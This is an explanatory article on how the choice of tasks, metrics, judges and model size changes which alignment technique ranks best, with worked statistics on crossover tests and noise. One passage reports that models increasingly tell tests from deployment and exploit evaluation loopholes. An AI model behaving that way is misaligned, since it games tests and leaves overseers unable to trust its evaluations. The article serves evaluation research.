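# How the choice of test domain affects which alignment technique looks better

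## What is being compared when one alignment technique is called better?

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) defines AI alignment as the attempt to build AI systems that behave in line with human intentions and values. An alignment technique is a way of training or supervising a model that should make its behaviour safer or closer to what people want. Researchers have proposed dozens, and a paper on a new one usually has a table in which it scores higher than the techniques it is compared with. Those scores come from particular tasks, and the same techniques sometimes rank differently on other tasks. This makes it hard to choose a technique for a task that nobody has tested.

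### Three families of technique

Preference optimization trains a model on judgments of which of two answers is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes alternative answers to a prompt, people choose the one they prefer, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that RLHF assumes that raters can recognise a good answer and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the preference pairs themselves. Its many variants, such as KTO and SimPO, differ mainly in the formula that training minimises.

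Oversight protocols address the case where the rater cannot tell which answer is good. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, a person or model usually weaker than they are, picks one. Dung and Mai describe the hope that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood and that each debater will expose the other's errors. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares both with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help. It also varies whether the researcher tells the arguing system which answer to defend (assigned roles) or the system defends the answer it would have chosen itself (open roles). Some of the tasks also had an information asymmetry, in which the debaters could read a source text that the judge could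 not.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls this approach "inherently subtractive" because it removes behaviour. It often uses preference optimization. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes companies using RLHF and related methods to stop models from giving out dangerous information even when users explicitly ask for it. Refusal training is still a distinct family because of what it teaches and because it can fail in two ways. The model may comply too easily and help attackers, or decline too easily and turn away people with harmless questions, which is known as over-refusal. A newer variant, safe completion, scores the safety of the model's answer and ignores the apparent intent of the request.

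"Better" means something different for each family of alignment techniques. Researchers score a preference-optimized model on its own answers. They score debate on how often the judge ends up right, and the debating models may not have changed. They score refusal training on two error rates: how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. It may be impossible to rank two refusal techniques until someone decides how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one harm. So the useful comparisons are between techniques in the same family, such as DPO against SimPO or debate against consultancy.

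### The choices inside a comparison

Behind any statement that technique A beats technique B there are at least seven choices.

| Choice | What the researcher settles | Part of the test domain? |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Which methods compete, and with what settings | No |
| Base model | The model family and size that every technique starts from | No |
| Training data | The examples from which each technique learns | No |
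| Test tasks | The questions or prompts in the test | Yes |
| Metric | The rule that turns outputs into a score | Yes |
| Judge | The person or model that decides which answer is right | No |
| Baseline | The simpler alternative that a technique has to beat | No |

The test domain is the kind of task, the prompts and the scoring. It doesn't include model size, the judge, or whether researchers train models with a technique or only test it on models that are already trained, as Kenton and colleagues did with debate. This distinction matters because some of the most striking known reversals in how techniques rank happened while the tasks stayed the same.

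In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) held the model family, optimizer and pool of training problems fixed, and tested the trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. In models with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), SimPO trailed supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, by 15.7 percentage points. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO led by 9.4 points. Li attributes the reversal to model size, and since the test was GSM8K both times, the domain does not appear to be the cause.

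Li's main scores count an answer only if it appears in the required format. Under a looser rule for finding the answer in the text, SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters drops by 4.9 points and that of supervised fine-tuning rises by 3.9, which would cut SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6. The lead at that size therefore comes largely from the metric, which is part of the test domain. The scoring rule can matter even more. Li's 3-billion-parameter base model, before any of the training, scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the loose one.

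Changing the judge can also reverse a result. Kenton and colleagues tested several judges on questions where judge and debaters had the same information. Their weakest judge, Google's small model Gemma 7B, did better alone than after a debate, while GPT-3.5 did better after a debate on the same kinds of question with the same debaters. When a language model grades free-text answers in a benchmark, it is both the judge and the scoring rule, and researchers should at least name the model.

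The choice of baseline deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Kenton and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. When they compared debate with direct answering, the result depended on the type of task. A reader who saw only the comparison with consultancy would miss this variation.

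Comparisons also differ in how far the training data are from the test domain. Li trained and tested on GSM8K problems, which makes that distance about as short as possible. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) increases it by pairing a source domain with a different target domain, and compares five preference optimization objectives, alongside supervised fine-tuning, across summarization, helpfulness and safety. According to its introduction, earlier work had not studied this systematically. Most published rankings can't isolate the effect of this distance because, as Li points out, each new algorithm comes with its own base models, datasets and tests, so any two papers differ in several ways at once.

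### The Benchmark Lottery

The worry that the choice of tasks determines which method looks better is older than most of these comparisons and comes from general machine learning research. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued that a method can look superior because it happens to suit the tasks that the research community has adopted. Their central example was SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks whose overall score is the average over all eight.

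The models came from *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* by Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), who rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, in one shared code base and found that most did not help much. Dehghani and colleagues took about 55 of these models, recomputed the average score for different subsets of the eight tasks, and ranked the models again each time.

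There are 70 ways to choose four tasks out of eight, and averaging over each subset gave six different winners. Almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another when comparing the top three in order, or the top five, even though two such subsets share two tasks on average. In a smaller group of architectures, the Universal Transformer came first on the benchmark's WSC task alone but fifth on all eight tasks together, where the Switch Transformer led.

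The whole ranking was steadier than its top. The average Kendall's tau between the ranking on a single task and the ranking on the full benchmark was 0.648, which means the two rankings put roughly 82% of model pairs in the same order. A tau of 0 would mean they agreed on half. Weak designs also stayed weak, and three of the architectures never reached the top five in any of the task selections that the paper lists. The order changed among models that scored nearly the same. In Narang and colleagues' table, the five best SuperGLUE averages lie within 0.81 of a point, and each is reported without an estimate of how much it would change if the model were retrained. Some of those 60 orders may therefore be noise. The study shows that a small lead on an average is a poor reason to call one model the best, which is a weaker conclusion than that the choice of tasks determines the whole ranking.

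One contrast in the original table is too large for that objection. A change called transparent attention scored about 17 points below the plain Transformer on SuperGLUE (54.3 to 71.7) but very slightly above it on English-to-German translation (26.8 to 26.6 BLEU). However, Narang and colleagues pre-trained the models for SuperGLUE and not for translation, so these figures can't show how much of the difference is due to the task and how much to the training.

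Dehghani and colleagues found similar instability in computer vision and in reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of 19 image tasks, 12 of the 32 models ranked first on at least one task. They also cite a case from research on recommender systems, which had no standard test, where the ranking of the same methods changed when researchers switched metrics.

Later, in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 newer designs and trained the baseline three times to measure how much its score varied by chance. Only two designs beat the baseline by a margin that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the runs that finished at a larger model size, every design still helped or hurt as it had before, but the ranking of the helpful ones bore no resemblance to the earlier ranking. The twelve test tasks were the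 same throughout, so changing the model size was enough to reorder designs that performed about equally well.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, investigated why benchmarks rank models differently. They ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and found an average tau of 0.52 between benchmarks. When they gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's own practice data before testing it, the average rose to 0.76. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from how well each model's earlier training had happened to prepare it for a given test. They also note that rankings on older image benchmarks carried over to new test sets surprisingly well. Both findings count against the most pessimistic reading of the lottery. However, the extra training requires practice data from the domain in question.

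### Why safety research depends on stand-ins

An engineer who doubts a published ranking of translation systems can test the systems on her own documents. Safety researchers mostly cannot do the equivalent, because they cannot sample from the domain they care about.

Debate is meant for overseeing AI systems stronger than their overseers, where no one has an answer key. But researchers need to know the right answer to score a debate, so Kenton and colleagues built their tasks from existing question sets with answer keys and cut each question down to two options. They also had to imitate the gap in ability, either by hiding an article from the judge or by using a weaker model as the judge. They acknowledge that no humans took part as judges and that the AI systems they used were far from superhuman in many respects.

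Rare harms pose a different difficulty because a test of ordinary requests will often miss them. Suppose one technique leaves a model that fails badly once in 10,000 requests, and another leaves one that is ten times safer, failing once in 100,000. On a test of 1,000 ordinary requests, there is about a 90% chance that neither model fails and the two techniques tie. To see a difference, researchers write prompts that provoke failure far more often than normal use would. The technique that holds up best against those prompts is not necessarily the one that fails least in normal use.

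*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A technique could therefore rank well because of behaviour that appears only during testing.

Dung and Mai, who ask which safety techniques would fail under the same conditions, concede that how techniques fare in new circumstances is "by its very nature uncertain". A ranking from a test domain is useful only to the extent that it carries over to the domain the test stands in for. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether the ranking holds from one test domain to another.

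## When does a change in ranking count as a flip?

Suppose technique A scores higher than technique B on maths problems and lower on safety prompts. Each technique may suit a different domain, or the two may be about equally good and chance put A ahead on one test and B on the other. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a treatment seems to help men but not women, and some of the most useful tools for telling real differences from chance come from clinical trials.

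### What can happen to a lead

A simple model splits every score into five parts:

score = overall mean + technique effect + domain effect + interaction + noise

The technique effect is how far a technique's average over all domains is above or below the overall mean. The domain effect is the same difference for a domain's average, and it is high where the questions are easy. The interaction is how much better or worse a technique does in a particular domain than the overall mean and the other two effects predict. Noise is whatever would change if researchers repeated the experiment.

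The scores in this table are invented, and for the moment they contain no noise.

| Domain | A | B | C | A minus B | A minus C | B minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 76 | 68 | 66 | +8 | +10 | +2 |
| Coding | 64 | 60 | 56 | +4 | +8 | +4 |
| Summarization | 60 | 57 | 51 | +3 | +9 | +6 |
| Safety | 56 | 59 | 47 | −3 | +9 | +12 |
| Average | 64 | 61 | 55 | +3 | +9 | +6 |

A's score of 56 on safety is the overall mean of 60, plus 4 because A is above average, minus 6 because safety is the hardest domain, and minus 2 for the interaction. B's score is 60 + 1 − 6 + 4 = 59. Subtracting one score from the other removes the overall mean and the domain effect, so in this model only interaction or noise can change the order of two techniques. On safety the interaction favours B by 6 points, which outweighs A's average lead of 3.

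Each pair of techniques in the table has a different outcome. A leads C by 8 to 10 points in every domain, so their order is stable. B's lead over C shrinks from 12 points on safety to 2 on maths but never reverses, which is compression. A leads B on maths and B leads A on safety, which is a ranking flip if both leads are larger than noise.

Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014), in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*, trace this distinction to the medical statistician Richard Peto, who in 1982 called crossovers important but less likely, and changes in size alone common but unimportant. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, disagree that changes in size are unimportant. If a treatment helps half the subgroups and does nothing for the rest, there is no crossover, but doctors would still want to know. Changes in size also matter for alignment techniques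 when one costs more than another, since a lead of 2 points may not justify the extra cost.

Compression depends on the scale, though. Going from 50% to 55% correct and from 90% to 95% are both gains of 5 points, but the first removes a tenth of the errors and the second removes half. A crossover remains under any such rescaling because the technique that did better on each test still does better.

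Real tables contain noise, and many have only one score per cell. Researchers cannot distinguish interaction from noise in such a table without a separate estimate of the noise.

### How much of the order changed

The simplest measure of how much two rankings differ is the share of technique pairs that change order. Between maths and safety in the invented table, one of the three pairs does (A and B), so the share is 1/3. When there are no ties, Kendall's tau gives the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals 1 minus twice the share, which here is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Between maths and coding, no pair changes order, so tau is 1. The four domains form six pairs. The share is 1/3 in the three that include safety and zero in the other three, so the average share is 1/6 and the average tau is 2/3.

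Both numbers depend only on the order of the techniques, so tau would be the same if B had beaten A on safety by 0.3 points instead of 3. Tau also stays at 1 when every lead has almost vanished but none has reversed. With only three techniques, it can take just four values (1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1), so a single near-tie can change it a lot. The share and tau therefore count nominal flips, and finding out which are real requires a test.

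### A test for crossovers

In 1985 the statisticians Gail and Simon published a test for this kind of crossover. For each domain, the researcher divides the difference between A and B by its standard error, the typical size of the error in that difference. The researcher then squares these ratios and adds them up separately for the domains that favour A and the domains that favour B. The researcher can claim a crossover only if the smaller sum passes a threshold.

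Suppose A leads by 4 points in one domain and trails by 3 in another, each with a standard error of 1. Dividing each difference by its standard error and squaring the result gives 16 and 9. *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual page for the statistical software SAS, gives the p-value for two domains as half the tail probability of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so the threshold at the usual 5% level is about 2.71. The smaller value, 9, is well above that, so this change in ranking counts as a flip.

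If A instead leads by 4 points in one domain, again with a standard error of 1, and trails by 0.3 in the other, with a standard error of 0.6, the sums are 16 and 0.25. The order of the scores still changes between domains, but 0.25 is far below the threshold of 2.71, so the data don't establish a flip.

The threshold comes from the worst case without a crossover, in which A is far better in one domain and exactly equal to B in the other. A false alarm then occurs if B leads in the second domain by more than 1.645 standard errors by chance, which happens 5% of the time. Squaring 1.645 gives the threshold of 2.71.

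A flip is more likely to appear by chance when there are more domains, so the threshold rises to about 5.43 for four. If every difference between A and B in the invented table had a standard error of 1.5, the smaller sum would be 4 and the test would not show a flip. A researcher who looked at all four domains but reported only maths and safety would compare the same 4 with the two-domain threshold of 2.71 and report a flip.

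A crossover can be quite likely and still too small to matter. Bayman and colleagues analyze a trial in which doctors cooled some patients during brain surgery. Among men, 69% of the cooled patients recovered well, against 57% of the others. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The effect of cooling differed between the sexes (p = 0.03), but the Gail-Simon test did not detect a crossover, because cooled women did worse by only about 0.4 standard errors. They also used a Bayesian method, which put the probability of some crossover at 64%, up from 16% before the data. The probability of a medically important benefit in one sex and an equally important harm in the other was practically zero.

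The scoring rule can matter here too. Boos and colleagues reprint the figures from an example in Gail and Simon's paper, with four subgroups of patients. When the outcome is the share of patients free of disease after three years, the smaller sum is about 4.3, below the threshold of 5.43. With relative hazards, which compare how often disease occurred over time, it is about 6.5, above the threshold. One subgroup went against the other three on both measures, but the evidence was strong enough to count as a flip only with relative hazards.

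The main weakness of the Gail-Simon test is that it misses many real crossovers. Boos and colleagues consider a trial in ten centres that is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the treatment's average effect. If the treatment helps in eight centres and harms patients in the other two, with the harm two-thirds as large as the benefit, the test has at most a 35% chance of detecting the crossover. Failing to detect a flip is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is stable.

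A claim of compression, meaning that a lead shrinks between domains without reversing, needs its own evidence. Suppose A leads by 3 points in one domain and by 1.5 in another, each with a standard error of 1. The leads differ by 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is well within chance, so these results don't show that A's advantage depends on the domain, even though only the 3-point lead is statistically significant. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, a medical tutorial, warns against inferring a difference from separate significance tests and recommends testing the difference between the effects directly.

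To claim that a gap has become negligible, a researcher must also set bounds in advance for what counts as negligible, then show that the gap's whole plausible range lies within them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such bounds. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference appears when there is no real difference.

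### Getting the standard errors right

All of this depends on the standard errors, which are easy to underestimate for language models. HumanEval, a coding test, has 164 problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that a score of around 50% on it has a standard error of 4 points. If a researcher compares two such scores as if they came from separate sets of problems, the gap has to reach 11 points to be significant.

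A paired comparison can detect smaller gaps. Both models answer the same problems, and the researcher subtracts their scores problem by problem. Hard problems tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Pairing reduces the smallest detectable gap to about 8 points, and also averaging several answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

Wang also separates two kinds of noise. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Rerunning a test on the same questions measures only the variation in answers, so a lead that holds up in every rerun may still be due to which questions happened to be on the test.

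*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about a domain concern the wider population. The paper notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population.

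Related questions give less information than the same number of independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The usual formula also gives error bars that are too narrow on small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

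Safety tests often use a language model as the judge, and the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also add noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors in safety and ideology tasks were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been, so the true ones were two to three times as large. Doubling the standard errors in the +4 and −3 example would cut the smaller sum from 9 to 2.25, and the flip would no longer pass.

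None of the remedies is new. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models this way, notes that every routine in the library is decades old.

### Variation between training runs

Error bars based on test questions describe one trained model. A claim about a training technique is broader, because training the same model again on the same data gives a somewhat different result even if only the seed changes. The seed is a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples.

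The amount that scores vary between repeated training runs differs greatly across studies. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness scores of five otherwise identical small models ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that training runs varied about twice as much as the usual error bar suggests. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives with three runs each, and the effect measured for one objective was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a single run could have shown either sign. But *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found preference optimization very stable, with standard deviations of only 0.4 to 1.1 points on the maths test GSM8K. Because the noise differs so much, researchers have to measure it in their own set-up.

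A pooled score can hide how much runs of the same technique differ on some problems. In *CaveBench* (2026), a physical reasoning benchmark, two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on problems with four events. On problems with six events, both scored 14.5%. The worse of two SimPO runs still beat the better KTO run by 13.5 points on the four-event problems, so SimPO led there whichever of these runs were compared.

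A flip that seemed secure can fail once run-to-run noise is included. In the +4 and −3 example, suppose the standard error of 1 reflects only the test questions, and each technique's score also varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2. Variances add, so with one run of each technique, the variance of the difference is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The smaller sum drops from 9 to 1, and the flip no longer passes. With four runs of each technique, the variance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the smaller sum is 3, and the flip just passes again.

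The Gail-Simon test assumes that the differences in separate subgroups are independent. This mostly holds in medical trials, where the subgroups contain different patients. Alignment researchers, however, usually test the same trained model in every domain, so one lucky training run can raise its score in several domains at once. Averaging over runs reduces this problem.

### Many comparisons and near-ties

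If a researcher tests all 45 pairs of ten techniques for a crossover at the 5% level, one or two false flips would be unsurprising even when there are no real ones. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models, compared all six pairs, and found that at least one difference looked significant in 19% of the simulations. Among six real models tested on 1,497 shared questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for the number of tests, and 3 did after it.

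The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 45 crossover tests over two domains, it raises the threshold from 2.71 to about 9.4. The +4 and −3 example has a smaller sum of 9, so it would pass easily if A and B were the only techniques in the study but narrowly fail if they were two of ten. Holm's method is less strict because it applies the Bonferroni level only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest.

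Most nominal flips should occur between techniques that are nearly tied. If two techniques are equally good in both domains, independent noise will put them in opposite orders half the time. If one is truly better by one standard error in both, the orders will still disagree about 27% of the time, falling to 4% at two standard errors and 0.3% at three. So ten equally good techniques would have an average tau of about zero between two domains, which looks like a complete lack of agreement even though the domain has no effect.

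### Comparing techniques over many datasets

The standard reference for comparing techniques overall is Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), which treats each dataset as one observation. Demšar doubts that averaging scores across domains is very meaningful, since a one-point difference may not mean the same thing on different tests, and recommends using ranks.

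One of Demšar's examples compares a decision-tree program, C4.5, with a tuned version of it on 14 datasets. The tuned version won on ten, lost on two and tied on two. Wilcoxon's test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign, and adds up the ranks separately for wins and losses, which gave 93 for the wins and 12 for the losses. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so the tuned version was better overall despite its two losses. For more than two techniques, Demšar recommends Friedman's test, which compares their average ranks, followed by pairwise comparisons corrected for multiple testing.

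Demšar also argues against the common practice of counting only significant wins. If A beats B on all of 1,000 independent datasets, but never significantly, nobody should attribute that to chance. The same reasoning applies to flips. Miller gives an invented example in which one model leads by 2.5 points on a maths test but trails by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on a multilingual test. Only the lead is significant, so anyone counting significant results would see no flip. But the two deficits are in the same direction, and Miller's standard errors give Gail-Simon sums of about 12.8 and 4.7. Both exceed the threshold for three domains, which is about 4.2, so the change counts as a flip, although it would not if the standard error on HumanEval were 2.6 points instead of 2.1.

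Demšar's tests can't detect flips. They treat variation in technique A's lead across datasets as noise around an overall difference, and that variation includes the interaction between technique and dataset. A technique can therefore be significantly better overall across 14 datasets and reliably worse on two of them.

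## Do preference optimization methods keep their order across tasks?

Researchers have compared preference optimization methods on tasks as different as grade-school maths, news summaries and harmful requests, and the reported ranking often changes from task to task. Few of these changes are clearly larger than noise, and some of the largest have a more likely cause than the task.

### What each method optimizes

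Most of these methods start from a model that has already learned to imitate good answers, and several keep a frozen copy of it as a reference. For a given prompt, let w be the answer that raters preferred and l the answer they rejected. Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer y, and π₀(y) the probability that the reference gives it. Two shorthands keep the formulas short:

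h(y) = log π(y) − log π₀(y)

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The value h(y) is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

RLHF has two steps. Engineers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r(y), by minimising

−log σ(r(w) − r(l))

This is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. They then let the main model write its own answers and adjust it to maximise the average of

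r(y) − β h(y)

The second term penalizes drifting from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the model. A simpler variant, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group's average reward.

DPO comes from solving the second step on paper. The model that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β). Rearranging this gives r(y) = β h(y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, so β h can replace r in the reward model's formula:

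−log σ(β h(w) − β h(l))

Standard DPO minimises its loss on a fixed set of preference pairs, and the model generates no answers during training.

KTO does without pairs. Each answer carries only a label, good or bad, and the quantity to minimise depends on the label:

good answer: λ₁ (1 − σ(β (h(y) − z)))

bad answer: λ₂ (1 − σ(β (z − h(y))))

Here z is the model's average drift from the reference and is the zero point for gains and losses. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much good and bad examples count.

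SimPO does without the reference. It uses a(y), the logarithm of π(y) divided by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and minimises

−log σ(β a(w) − β a(l) − γ)

The margin γ is the amount by which the preferred answer should outscore the other. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability.

Two other variants, IPO and ORPO, appear in most comparisons. IPO minimises the square of h(w) − h(l) − 1/(2β), which pushes the gap between the two answers toward a fixed size, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and needs no reference model.

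In 2024 the main dispute was between PPO and DPO. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ivison and colleagues found PPO slightly ahead on several benchmarks. Li points out that the work by Ivison and colleagues and a study by Xu and colleagues each covered only two or three algorithms. Newer comparisons include many more.

### From 19 points to half a point

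Li did about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. The main experiment compared eight algorithms at up to four model sizes, and all the training used GSM8K problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, Li also tested five of the methods on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores are percentages of problems solved. SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
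|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.00 | 26.58 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 27.04 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 26.64 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 26.50 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 26.72 |
| Spread | 19.33 | 0.54 |

Five of the ten pairs of methods change order between the two tests, so Kendall's tau is 0. SGRPO falls from first to fourth, and SimPO rises from last to second. Li calls this an inversion.

The MATH scores are too close to support that description. A score of about 27% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.63 points, which is more than the whole spread of scores. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.9 points if their errors are independent. Among the five pairs that change order, the widest gap on MATH is SFT's lead of 0.46 points over SGRPO. Dividing that gap by its standard error and squaring the result gives about 0.3, far below the Gail-Simon threshold of 2.71.

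A paired comparison would be more sensitive, but even the widest gap, 0.54 points, would then be significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than 4% of the problems. Li also evaluated each method on MATH only once, so the scores include unmeasured variation between training runs. A 19-point spread shrinks to almost nothing, and there are five nominal flips in the order.

The six trained models that Li tested averaged between 59.01% and 59.48% on three general tests, which covered science questions, sentence completion and pronouns. The original model averaged 59.30% before this training. Training on GSM8K had barely changed these abilities, so the methods' scores differed little.

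The MATH result is harder to interpret because Li gives no MATH score for the original model. In either case, a tie on a task absent from training is weak evidence that the methods teach that task equally well. Testing that would require training on MATH problems.

Li's second experiment compared 20 versions of DPO, with five runs of each at 1.5 billion parameters. None was significantly better than plain DPO on GSM8K after a Bonferroni correction, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that engineers can safely use plain DPO.

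This null result is weaker than it sounds. ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPO 49.8%, but even this 4.1-point gap missed the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.013, threshold 0.0026). The experiment therefore could not reliably detect differences of a few points, although Li states that it could detect a difference of 1 point. Also, 12 of the 20 variants ended training with exactly the same loss in all five runs. Li traces this to a bug that kept the random seed from changing the data order, so the runs were not fully independent.

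### Scoring rules and model size

The strict scoring rule, which requires the answer in a set format, matters little for the 1.5-billion-parameter models. Each method's strict and loose scores on GSM8K differ by at most 1.4 points, and the methods rank in the same order under both rules, so formatting does not explain SimPO's last place.

At 3 billion parameters, whether SFT improved the score depends on the scoring rule. SFT raised the score from 10.7% to 18.0% under the strict rule but lowered it from 62.9% to 44.3% under the loose one, and both differences are more than five standard errors. Since the scoring rule is part of the test domain, this counts as a change of domain that reverses the ranking of SFT and the original model, at least for this one trained model. The same reversal occurs with DPO, while SimPO did worse than the original model under both rules.

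At 7 billion parameters, the order of the methods depends on whether the strict or the loose rule is used. Under the strict rule, SimPO comes first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO, IPO, KTO and SFT. Under the loose rule, it comes fourth with 81.0%, and DPO leads with 85.0%. SimPO therefore changes places with DPO, IPO and KTO, but none of these three reversals is significant under the Gail-Simon test when the scores are treated as independent. SimPO's lead over DPO under the strict rule is 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the smaller of the test's two sums is about 2.

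Li tested whether SimPO's rise between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters came from the training method rather than model size. The 7-billion-parameter models were trained with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, while the main runs on smaller models updated the whole network. Li therefore trained the 3-billion-parameter models both ways. SFT scored 18.4% with full training and 18.0% with LoRA, DPO scored 14.4% and 16.0%, and SimPO scored 6.9% both times. LoRA made little difference, so model size is the likely cause.

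Model size has a smaller effect under the loose rule, where SimPO goes from 12.5 points behind SFT to only a near-tie. The 7-billion-parameter scores also have no usable estimate of variation between runs, because the seed bug made repeated runs identical and Li reran the corrected code only at 1.5 and 3 billion. At 1.5 billion, the correction lowered SimPO's average from 43.4% to 38.7%, so a single run can be off by several points.

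### SimPO's last place and its settings

Meng, Xia and Chen, who introduced SimPO in 2024, reported that it beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. In both tests, a language model judges answers to chat requests. In Li's corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO trails DPO by 10.4 points on GSM8K, a maths test. The order of the two methods therefore appears to reverse between chat and maths.

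However, the two studies also used different base models, model sizes and training data, and very different values of β for SimPO. Li set β to 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO. That is a common choice for DPO, which adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer. SimPO averages them over the tokens, so for a 200-token answer, β multiplies numbers that are roughly 200 times smaller. Meng and colleagues used values of 2 to 2.5 in their main experiments, at least 20 times Li's. Li writes that the 20 DPO variants used their published default settings, but Li's β for SimPO does not match the original paper.

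The choice of β and γ could matter because SimPO's training pushes two answers apart with a force proportional to σ(γ − β(a(w) − a(l))). With β = 2 and γ = 1, within the range Meng and colleagues used, this factor is 0.73 when a(w) and a(l) are equal. It falls to 0.05 once a(w) exceeds a(l) by 2, so training largely leaves that pair alone. With Li's values of β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, it falls only from 0.62 to 0.57, so training keeps pushing on pairs that the model already separates well. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far the trained model moves.

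Poor tuning is therefore a serious alternative to the explanation that SimPO is bad at maths. But it isn't a complete explanation, because SimPO ranked first at 7 billion parameters with the same β.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned each method more carefully in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* and found much smaller differences. They tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. They covered summarization and instruction following, and checked their main result on maths with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. This conflicts with both a large general advantage for SimPO and a typical deficit of 10 points.

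The remaining difference was that pairwise methods did better than pointwise ones. Pairwise methods, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, train on the gap between two answers, while pointwise methods raise the probability of each good answer and lower that of each bad one separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that differences in performance appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, so even this one may disappear on an easy or very hard test.

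### Seventeen algorithms on two tasks

Spangher and colleagues also tuned every method, in over 3,500 training runs on models with 2 billion parameters. They compared 17 algorithms on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless answers. Unlike Li, they trained separate models for each task, so each method was tested on a task it had learned from. They scored each trained model by the share of 200 prompts on which a judge preferred its answer to that of the SFT model it started from.

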